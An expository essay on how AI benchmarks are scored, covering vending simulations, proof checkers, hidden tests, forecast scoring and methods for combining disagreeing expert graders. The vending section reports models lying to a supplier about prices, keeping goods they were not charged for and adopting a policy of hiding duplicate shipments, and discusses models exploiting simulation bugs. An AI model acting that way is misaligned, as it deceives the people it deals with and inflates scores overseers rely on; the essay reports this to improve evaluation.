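Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic on a real counterpart to its vending simulation, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase. In the second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks, but people still stocked the shelves and helped the AI out of awkward situations with customers. The AI was also ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that US law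 bans such contracts.

Simulated profits have since become large. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gives average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Recent real AI-run businesses have done worse. Schäfer reported the same month, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, that a shop in San Francisco was losing money. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

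This comparison isn't controlled, because a café is harder to run than a vending machine and a human manager might also have lost money at the same address. Nobody can calculate a correlation from these cases, but they are a good reason not to read a simulated balance as a forecast of profit.

Real trials can still improve a simulation. After running real vending machines, Andon Labs updated its simulation to include suppliers who try to exploit the model or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. This makes the test more realistic, but it covers only problems that somebody has already encountered. Anthropic writes that simulations "only get you so far" and gives the variety of unexpected situations as one reason for running a real shop.

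### Why stronger models make faults matter more

Designers can check only a small share of the actions a simulation allows, and they naturally start with the ones they expect. A weak model may stay close to those, but a stronger one searches further. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers an error that makes the plan look extremely profitable. A model that considers 10 random plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. A model that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find several, and if it picks the plan with the best simulated result, it will pick a faulty one. If designers had compared the simulation with reality using the weaker model, they would probably have missed the error.

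A model can deliberately exploit an error only if it learns that the error benefits it, either during the test or from earlier training in the simulation. A year of Vending-Bench gives it many chances to learn how the suppliers behave. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs also found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for, and that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

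Andon Labs treats these cases as misconduct by the models. They are not necessarily faults in the simulation, since a real supplier might also believe a false quote. But real wholesalers would probably notice missing payments eventually and stop delivering. If the simulated ones never do, the final balance includes money that a real business would not have kept. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, the leader, never lied, so a high score doesn't require deception.

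The score alone doesn't show whether a model succeeded through skill or by exploiting errors in the simulation. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the paper on the original version, partly defines saturation as the point where models consistently understand and use the simulation's underlying rules. A model that had found a bug would also fit that description.

Testers should examine the best runs most closely, because those are the most likely to have benefited from an error in the simulation. In a vending simulation, they can trace every can to an invoice and every dollar to a sale, which would expose goods that the model never paid for. They can also repeat the winning strategy in a simulation that another team built independently, or try it on a small scale in reality. If they fix a fault, they need to rerun all the models, including those that never used it, because the old and new scores come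 from different tests.

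## Scoring against proofs, tests and real outcomes

Testers can avoid the errors of a simulation by scoring a model with external checks that don't depend on an expert's opinion of the answer. Software can verify a proof, a computer can run and time a program, and testers can compare a forecast with the outcome once it is known. But people still choose the question and set the rules, and a mistake in either can make a correct result worthless.

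### Proof checkers and formal statements

A proof checker such as Lean verifies proofs written in a formal language, where every step must follow by fixed rules from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. Other software, including AI models, may help write the proof, but a small core program called the kernel checks the finished version, so a bug in the other software cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted.

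The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, because a single wrong word can change its meaning. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra about maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map gives the factor by which it stretches or shrinks small volumes. If that determinant is a non-zero constant, two inputs very close together never share an output. The conjecture was that no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are, so another polynomial map can always undo the first.

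The conjecture covers the complex numbers and similar number systems. Suppose a translator writes "any field" instead, which also includes arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. In that system x + x² has the derivative 1 + 2x, which is 1 because 2 equals 0, yet it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. A model could refute the mistranslated conjecture in one line, Lean would accept the refutation, and the tester might mistake it for a breakthrough.

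Some simple checks catch such errors. Two people can translate the problem separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The translator can also try to prove an easy known case. The one-dimensional Jacobian conjecture is easy to prove for the complex numbers, so anyone who tried to prove it from the faulty statement would have found the counterexample x + x². The translator can also look for at least one object that meets all the assumptions, because any claim about objects that don't exist is trivially true. A very short solution to a famous problem is also a reason to reread the statement.

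Before the test, the organisers should publish the exact formal statement, the version of the checker and its library, the budget for each problem, whether a disproof counts as a solution, and which axioms are permitted. Lean lets an author mark a gap in a proof with "sorry" or add a new axiom, but it can also print everything a finished proof assumes, so a grader can automatically reject proofs with gaps or unpermitted axioms.

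### Hard to find, quick to check

The correctly stated Jacobian conjecture is also false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao explains the counterexample, which came out of work with the AI model Claude Fable, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The counterexample is a map from three numbers to three numbers whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

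Readers can check part of this by hand. The third output is 2a − 3a²b − a³c for inputs a, b and c. The first point gives 0 because a is 0. The second gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0, and the third gives the same sum with the signs reversed. The other two outputs take a few minutes more, and a computer can compute the determinant immediately.

Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Its polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, and about 1,300 coefficients all had to be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, which gives 360 for the three polynomials that make up the map.

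In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, another proof checker. Their entry is dated 20 July 2026, the day of the announcement, and versions for Lean appeared the same day. Tao later explained the map by building it from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, so it splits in three ways into a linear and a quadratic part, which is why three inputs give the same output. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step, but the verification did not require one.

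The verification also does not show how much of the work the model did. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. A benchmark that measures what a model can do alone has to use a fixed prompt and rule out human help, as First Proof did starting with its second batch.

Checking a formal proof takes from seconds to hours, and repeating the check gives the same result. Scores still vary with the choice of problems and between attempts, because a model may find a proof once and miss it the next time. To compare two systems, a tester can set aside every problem that both solved or both failed. If the systems are equally good, each remaining problem is equally likely to have been solved by either one. One system will win all of five such problems one time in 16, and all of six one time in 32, so the tester needs at least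 six to meet the usual 5% standard. Luck could easily explain why GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 Erdős conjectures while four other models settled none. Strong systems need longer tests because they seldom disagree. If they disagree on one problem in 20, a test of 120 problems will produce about six disagreements, and one system would have to win all six to meet the standard.

### Hidden tests and measured performance

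Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so testers run it and check the results. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes the usual format for tasks that change an existing program. The model gets a request but not all of the tests. Some tests fail on the original program and pass once the requested change works. Others pass both before and after the change, to check that it hasn't broken what already worked.

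A tester can check the tests by running them on programs of known quality. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 changes to large software projects, requires the expert's solution to score 1.0, and both the untouched project and a change that does nothing to score 0. Nearly half the tasks also come with lazy solutions, cheating solutions or valid alternatives, which the grader has to classify correctly. Valid alternatives matter most for strong models, which are more likely to solve a task in a way the expert didn't think of.

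Speed, cost and accuracy have no built-in pass mark, so a model's program can score higher than an expert's. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the model did so on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. The model started each run with a working program and had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it, using development data. Hidden test cases then determined the score, and the model won a task only if it scored higher than the expert solution. GPT-6.1 Sol won 81 tasks, GLM-5.3 won 67 and Grok 4.7 won 61. Claude's margin was more than five points in 72 of its 86 wins.

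This is strong evidence that models can write scientific code that outperforms a recorded expert version. It is weaker evidence that they outperform experts, because an expert with the same 12 hours, the same data and a known scoring rule might also have improved on that version. It also doesn't show that Claude, with 86 wins, is better than GPT-6.1 Sol, with 81. Their results must differ on at least five tasks. If they differ on exactly five, Claude won all five, and five tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in 16. If they differ on more, the evidence is weaker. Luck is unlikely to explain Claude's lead of 19 wins over GLM-5.3, however their wins overlap.

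*FrontierCS 2* (2026) gets its expert standard from published research. Its builders take a paper's code, delete the part that implements the paper's main contribution, and keep that part as the hidden reference. The reference runs on the paper's own workloads, so the comparison doesn't depend on numbers copied from the paper. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that models had five hours and no internet access, and that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 28 passes.

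A score is easier to interpret when compared with a weak baseline as well as an expert one. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) provides both for 12 tasks in physics, astronomy and neuroscience. The weak baseline is a simple program that uses no knowledge of the field, and the expert baseline reproduces a published method. The paper scores both on withheld data. In a task on the Higgs boson, they score 0.400 and 0.687. A model that scored 0.65 would have covered 87% of the distance between them, although 0.65 out of 1 looks mediocre on its own.

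On seven of the 12 tasks, at least one of eight models scored higher on average than the published method. This is a looser standard than one model beating the method on all seven, because a different model can succeed on each task. The Higgs task has a good example of a scoring rule that is hard to exploit. The model has to give a range for an unknown quantity, and narrower ranges score higher. The rule also penalises ranges that miss the true value too often, which discourages absurdly narrow ones.

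### Time limits, refusals and repeated runs

The time limit can affect which model scores highest. On the 26 long engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026), every model scored higher with more time. GPT-6 Astra did better under short limits, but Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the full limit. A tester who had seen these results could have set the limit to favor either model.

The rules should also cover runs that end early. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) measures how much agents can speed up existing programs. The provider's safety filters stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs, and the benchmark counts those runs as failures. The model scores 59.4% with them and 65.6% without them. Both figures are useful, since a buyer would also lose the blocked runs, but the main score has to follow the rule the tester announced beforehand.

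Hidden tests can score a run within minutes or hours of its end, but one run per task can be very misleading. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), three sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same particle physics task, with the same settings, scored between 8% and 89% of the expert reference. The scientific coding test ran each system only once per task. Such swings partly cancel out over 100 tasks, so Claude's total of 86 wins is more reliable than any single win, but readers can't conclude much from which 14 tasks it lost.

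When scores include partial credit, a tester can estimate the necessary number of tasks as

n ≈ 8 × (s/d)²,

where d is the true average gap between two systems and s is the standard deviation of the gap from task to task. This many tasks gives about an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. If s were 35 points, which is a guess, confirming a true gap of 3.6 points would take about 760 tasks instead of 100. Experts write these tasks by hand, so a tester will often have to report a tie.

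### What hidden tests leave out

A program that passes its tests behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought to test, but it may still write customers' passwords to a log file or be too tangled for anyone to maintain. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) tried to measure some of what ordinary tests leave out. They gave coding agents 60 vague but realistic requests and graded the results against hidden criteria, such as whether the agent truthfully reported what it had done. To pass, an attempt had to meet every important criterion, and more than half of these concerned something other than whether the code worked.

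The best three models passed 31–34% of attempts. Heiner and colleagues built every task around a point where a leading model had failed, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. Their method also reintroduces expert opinion, because engineers wrote the criteria that a model judge applied. Tests can be wrong as well as incomplete.

### Scoring forecasts

A forecast about the future has no answer key that could leak, because the answer doesn't exist yet. It does need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening:

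| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Average Brier score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no other forecast does better. A rule with this property is called proper. The absolute error in the last column, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not proper, because a forecaster gets the best average by claiming to be certain.

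The table also shows why forecasting contests need so many questions. The forecaster who says 80% is slightly worse than the one who says 70%, but scores better whenever the event happens. A tester who counted wins would therefore favor the worse forecaster on about 70% of questions like this one. The true gap in average score is only 0.01, while the standard deviation of the gap is about 0.092. By the formula above, the tester would need about 670 independent questions to tell the two apart. Ten questions about the same election are not independent, and provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten.

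A Brier score means little by itself because it depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. Forecasters have to answer the same questions for their scores to be comparable, and the comparison is informative when it includes people whose ability readers already understand.

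The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scoring system. Their lead was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time.

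The teams may still be unequal despite this tie. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could truly be ahead by about six points. Metaculus would need more than a thousand times as many questions to confirm a true gap of 0.26 points. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer than which team is ahead now.

The result also depends on which bots make up the team. All 274 bots together scored 12.08 points below the professionals. On a leaderboard of individuals, four professionals ranked above every bot, although the number of professionals in the top ten fell from nine to six in one season. The summer result therefore supports the claim that a team of the best bots is close to a team of professionals, but not that a typical bot is. In any such contest, the organiser should pick the bots by their results on other questions, because picking them by their results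 on the scored questions gives the team credit for luck.

Before the first forecast, organisers should settle the wording of each question, the source that will decide it, the deadline, the treatment of missing forecasts and a rule on market prices. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes its conclusion, partly because an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells such people's forecasts, but organisers can easily test its objection by scoring the market price as a forecast and checking whether any AI beats it.

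Forecasts about the coming months take months to score, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one that made them. Checking the forecasts for consistency can give an earlier signal, but it can't show that they are right.

### Blind tests against unpublished experiments

An unpublished experimental result can be used to check a prediction in the same way. The standard example is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which protein scientists have run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. The organisers ask for proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or will soon solve, and have not made public. They release only the amino acid sequences. Teams submit predicted shapes by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with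 the measured structures.

The main score averages the percentages of the chain that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the measured position. An ångström is about the width of a small atom. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the chain within those distances would score 83.75. In 2020 the median score of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was 92.4, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to an experiment. Laboratories established AlphaFold's accuracy by measuring the shapes, so nobody had to be better than AlphaFold at predicting them.

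Testers in other fields could copy several features of CASP. Laboratories hold the answers, teams submit their predictions before seeing them, and the judges are people who didn't enter. Its main drawback is its small size, with fewer than a hundred proteins in a typical round. That was enough to show AlphaFold's large lead in 2020, but it might not be enough to separate two systems that both score above 90. At that level, a prediction may also differ from the measured structure because the measurement is partly wrong or because the protein moves between several shapes.

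*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents, which must predict how experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine will rank a set of candidates. It has 16 private tasks from unpublished laboratory work and 100 public tasks from recent papers. Because the public answers are online and the agents have web access, the benchmark removes identifying details, screens what the agents' tools return, and stops a run if the agent comes across the source. The private tasks are less exposed to this problem, but there are only 16, so two strong agents would rarely produce the six one-sided results needed to separate them.

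Experimental noise also lowers the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Suppose a laboratory measures the same 50 materials twice, and the two sets of results correlate at 0.81. If the errors in the two sets are independent and about equally large, a perfect predictor of the true values would correlate at only about 0.9 with either set, because 0.9 is the square root of 0.81. A model at 0.88 would then have almost no room to improve, and a score of 0.95 would be a reason to check whether test data had leaked to the model. Testers should therefore repeat at least some measurements before they rank any models.

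### The bias towards work that can be checked

Every method in this section selects for tasks that end in a proof, a measurement or an event. CASP, for example, can use only proteins whose structures a laboratory has determined. This selection can hide how well a model does the whole job. Suppose 30 of an engineer's 100 working hours go to tasks with a reliable check, and a model succeeds at 90% of that work and 40% of the rest, or 55% overall. If its success on the checkable work rises to 99%, a benchmark made only of those tasks looks almost solved, but overall success rises only to 57.7%. A tester can expose this problem by sampling tasks from the whole job and then reporting how many lacked a check.

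In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that this bias is becoming more serious. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their main concern is the prediction that AI will soon automate AI research, because most evaluations of that prospect use tasks with easily verified results. They cite a study by their own group, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents produced two research papers. Expert reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and criticised poorly motivated experiments, a lack of novelty and almost unreadable writing.

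Other evidence points the same way. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in METR's tests of judgment, none of the evaluations that models designed was useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of the research tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks predicted tasks 33 and 41 times as long, and Naam finds that the discrepancy is growing. But this compares real work with a projection, which could also be wrong about checkable tasks.

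The best reply is that the gap exists but may not be growing. Two rejected papers from one study show low performance at one time, and showing a trend requires measurements from at least two times. A rejection can also hide progress, because a nearly acceptable paper gets the same verdict as a hopeless one.

Another part of the reply is that experts can turn some open-ended work into tasks a model can train on. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training on expert-built tasks raised a model's score by 13.1 points on a model-graded benchmark. That figure comes from regrading the model's attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the benchmark's original judge. The study's own judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, so the two may share preferences. Forecasting offers better evidence. It takes judgment and no formula gives the answer, yet bots closed almost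 all of a 20-point gap in about a year. Narayanan has since written that the limitations the group found in open-ended research could soon be overcome.

Kapoor and colleagues could answer that forecasting counts as checkable work, since events eventually settle every question and developers can train models on past ones. That seems right, and it limits the disagreement to work that no later event settles, such as deciding which research question is worth asking. Existing evidence shows that models are weak at such work, but not that they are falling further behind on it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. If they keep the tasks the same and include papers by people, without telling the reviewers which papers those are, the results could show whether the gap is widening.

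## Making an answer key from experts who disagree

When no proof, test or later event can settle a question, the answer key has to come from experts, who often disagree. The right remedy depends on why they disagree. Suppose three of five pharmacists say a certain patient can safely take ibuprofen, and the other two say the patient can't.

One of the two may have misread the patient's age. Asking the same pharmacist again a week later would probably expose this slip. Or the two may specialise in kidney disease and know of a risk that the others don't, in which case the examiner should consult more kidney specialists instead of counting votes. The question may also leave out the dose, so that pharmacists assumed different doses and gave different answers. In that case, the examiner needs to rewrite it. Or the evidence may be mixed, so that well-informed pharmacists with the same facts still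 disagree. The examiner can then record the split as the answer or drop the question.

To find out which reason applies, the examiner can ask each expert for a one-sentence explanation along with the answer, show everyone the explanations, and ask again. This usually reveals slips and missing details. The examiner should keep the first answers, because experts who have read one another's reasons no longer give independent opinions.

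### Physicians grading health advice

In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians judge whether a model's reply to a health question meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one reply with one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

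For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the conversation left anything uncertain. Graders split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, but on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information. People who write questions can fix missing information. If doing so brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, the overall rate in this sample would fall from about 19% to 13%. Most of the disagreement would remain, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain it.

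Strict and lenient graders were not the main cause of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders reduced the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. Grading within one's own specialty made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because each physician's specialty was inferred from the cases they graded. Slips may explain a good deal of the disagreement, but they can't be counted from this data because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

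### Agreement beyond chance

Two physicians agreed on roughly 77.5% of HealthBench cases, which sounds better than it is. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of all judgments. Two people who marked cases at random, but at that same rate, would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of them. Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect with the formula

(A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For HealthBench it gives (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. The two most common versions differ in how they calculate C. Cohen's kappa uses each expert's own rate of giving each answer, while Krippendorff's alpha pools the answers of all the experts.

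Chance also inflates the 71% agreement between graders in GDPval, the office-work benchmark. The graders scored each comparison 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and Patwardhan and colleagues define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Chance agreement is then always at least 50%, so the corrected figure is at most 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance because the usual statistics apply less directly to ordered scores, but both kappa and alpha have versions for such scores. The researchers also found that graders agreed more about weaker models, which they attribute to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. Part of the higher agreement could be chance, since two graders who each picked the human's work at random 90% of the time would agree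 on 82% of comparisons.

Experts agree far more when the criteria are factual. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, used the same kind of agreement measure as GDPval on criteria such as computed values and required fields. On 50 tasks, pairs of human raters agreed 99.8% of the time. An examiner could remove almost all disagreement by asking only factual questions, but the test would leave out much of what makes a report or a treatment plan good.

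Chance-corrected agreement figures can mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose two experts each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, so they agree on 82% of the questions. If half the correct answers are yes, chance agreement is 50% and the corrected figure is 0.64. If 95% are yes, chance agreement rises to about 76% and the corrected figure falls to 0.25, although the experts are just as accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) discuss this paradox in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, along with a more basic limit of all agreement statistics, which is that two people who get every yes-or-no question wrong will agree perfectly.

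### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of nine such experts would be right 98% of the time.

Real experts have often read the same textbooks. Suppose the three all learned the same outdated rule, which gives the wrong answer to one question in ten. To be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 89% of the other questions. The majority is now right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more experts with the same training could not raise this above 90%.

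Shared mistakes also make unanimous votes less trustworthy. A unanimous answer from the three experts would be right 98.5% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 86% of the time with the outdated rule. An examiner who rechecked only the split votes would miss the questions affected by the rule.

Philosophers have studied this problem in work on juries. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that votes in many expert panels are not independent, because they all depend on the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace independence with weaker assumptions and prove that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. A fourth expert who trained elsewhere may therefore be more useful to an examiner than several who trained with the first three.

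### Estimating experts' reliability without a key

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight. An examiner who knew which experts were more reliable could give them more weight, but measuring reliability seems to require an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without one for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer.

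The agreement rates between experts contain the missing information. Suppose experts A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally common among the correct answers. A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the experts make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on both answers, A's accuracy follows from

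0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The square root is 0.8, and halfway between 0.8 and 1 is 0.9, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. A gets the highest figure because A agrees with both B and C more often than they agree with each other.

The Dawid–Skene method is more general. It allows more than two answers, and it estimates a separate error rate for each correct answer, so it can recognise an expert who rarely misses a dangerous drug combination but often raises false alarms. It works in a loop:

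1. Use the majority vote as a provisional key.
2. Estimate how often each expert gives each answer when the provisional answer is yes, and how often when it is no.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, retold here with drug combinations, 20% of the combinations are harmful. The first expert says "harmful" for 75% of the harmful ones but also for 40% of the safe ones. The second does so for 65% and 30%, and the third for 90% and 20%. For one combination, the first two say "harmful" and the third says "safe". The two possibilities have these weights:

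- Harmful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The combination therefore has only an 11% probability of being harmful, even though two of the three experts judged it harmful. Those two raise many false alarms, and the third rarely misses a harmful combination.

The method usually needs at least three experts. With two experts and yes-or-no answers, the four possible pairs of votes supply three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the share of correct answers that are yes and two error rates for each expert. Three experts give seven frequencies and seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for three observers in medicine, using an example of three radiologists. The experts must also be better than chance, because the votes would look the same if every answer and every error rate were reversed. *Noisy-Label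 Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that the loop can stop before it reaches the best solution, so an examiner should run it from several starting points.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid–Skene in a simulation with three annotators per item, who missed one kind of answer more often than the other. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. Two of the 12 simulated annotators were adversarial, and in a variant without them, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. With a panel of honest experts, the gain would probably be closer to that smaller range.

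The method still depends on the experts making their mistakes independently. If B and C went to the same school and shared more mistakes, they might agree on 80% of questions instead of 62%, with no change in their accuracy. The calculation above would then estimate accuracy at 75% for A, 97% for B and 82% for C. A would come out last despite still being the best expert, because B and C confirm each other's mistakes. With only these three experts, the examiner couldn't detect the error, because the wrong figures fit the votes perfectly.

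A fourth expert makes it possible to test the assumption that the experts are independent. If they are, the figure for A and B multiplied by the figure for C and D must equal the figure for A and C multiplied by the figure for B and D. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) develops this kind of test for larger groups. However, comparing the experts with one another cannot reveal a mistake that they all make.

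### Showing that a model exceeds its annotators

Agreement rates can also show that a model is more accurate than the people who wrote the key. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) calculates an upper bound on average human accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the human upper bound, the model is superhuman in the sense that it is more accurate than the average annotator. This doesn't establish that it is more accurate than the best annotator or the panel as a whole.

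The cap on human accuracy assumes that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. This seems safe, since easy questions are easy for everybody. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, so their rate of agreement is at least the product of their accuracies. If two equally good annotators agree on 81% of questions, neither can be right more than 90% of the time, because 0.9² is 0.81. For a larger group, the cap on average accuracy is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs. The strict version also pairs each annotator with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement and raises the cap. Without these self-pairs, the cap on the average physician's accuracy in HealthBench would be about 88%, provided that each case has a right verdict.

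The model's figure is how often it agrees with the majority vote. This is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under a second assumption, that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to make the same mistake.

If three independent experts are each right 80% of the time, each pair agrees on 68% of the questions, and the strict cap is 88.7%. Even a perfect model would agree with their majority only 89.6% of the time, so the method could barely certify it. With five such experts, the cap would fall to 86.3% and the perfect model's agreement would rise to 94.2%. An examiner who wants to certify a strong model should therefore pay for more annotators per question. Xu and colleagues advise having more annotators than there are possible answers.

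Xu and colleagues applied the method to a language test in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test has 10,000 questions with five annotators each. The strict cap on human accuracy was 90.4%, and the version without self-pairs was 87.9%. SemBERT, a language model published in 2020, agreed with the majority on 91.9% of questions, above both caps. Xu and colleagues report 0.9999 confidence that SemBERT beat the average annotator.

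The 0.9999 confidence uses the lower cap. With the strict cap, the same formula gives only about 0.71. The lower cap is reasonable here because it is valid if the annotators are equally accurate and only slightly too low if they are not. But even the 0.9999 figure accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, and it assumes that both conditions about the annotators and the model hold.

Xu and colleagues found that both of those conditions held on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people and several models named the most common colour or shape in a picture. When the human majority named the wrong shape, the weaker model was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. These models had learned from computer-generated pictures, so they probably had little chance to pick up human habits. Language models learn from human writing and often from labels by similar annotators,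 which makes the second condition much more doubtful for them. Xu and colleagues recommend getting true answers to at least a few questions to check that condition directly.

### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

Sometimes no single expert knows enough to answer a question. A cardiologist may be confident that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial answers.

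Each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialty. The examiner picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer is in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the examiner records that specialist's option as the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the examiner flags the option as wrong. The examiner then counts how often the model chose a flagged option.

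Suppose a model chooses the flagged option on a share q of the flagged questions. Whenever the model is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The flag is equally likely to be on any of them, so it catches one mistake in K − 1. The model's error rate is therefore (K − 1)q, and its accuracy is

1 − (K − 1)q.

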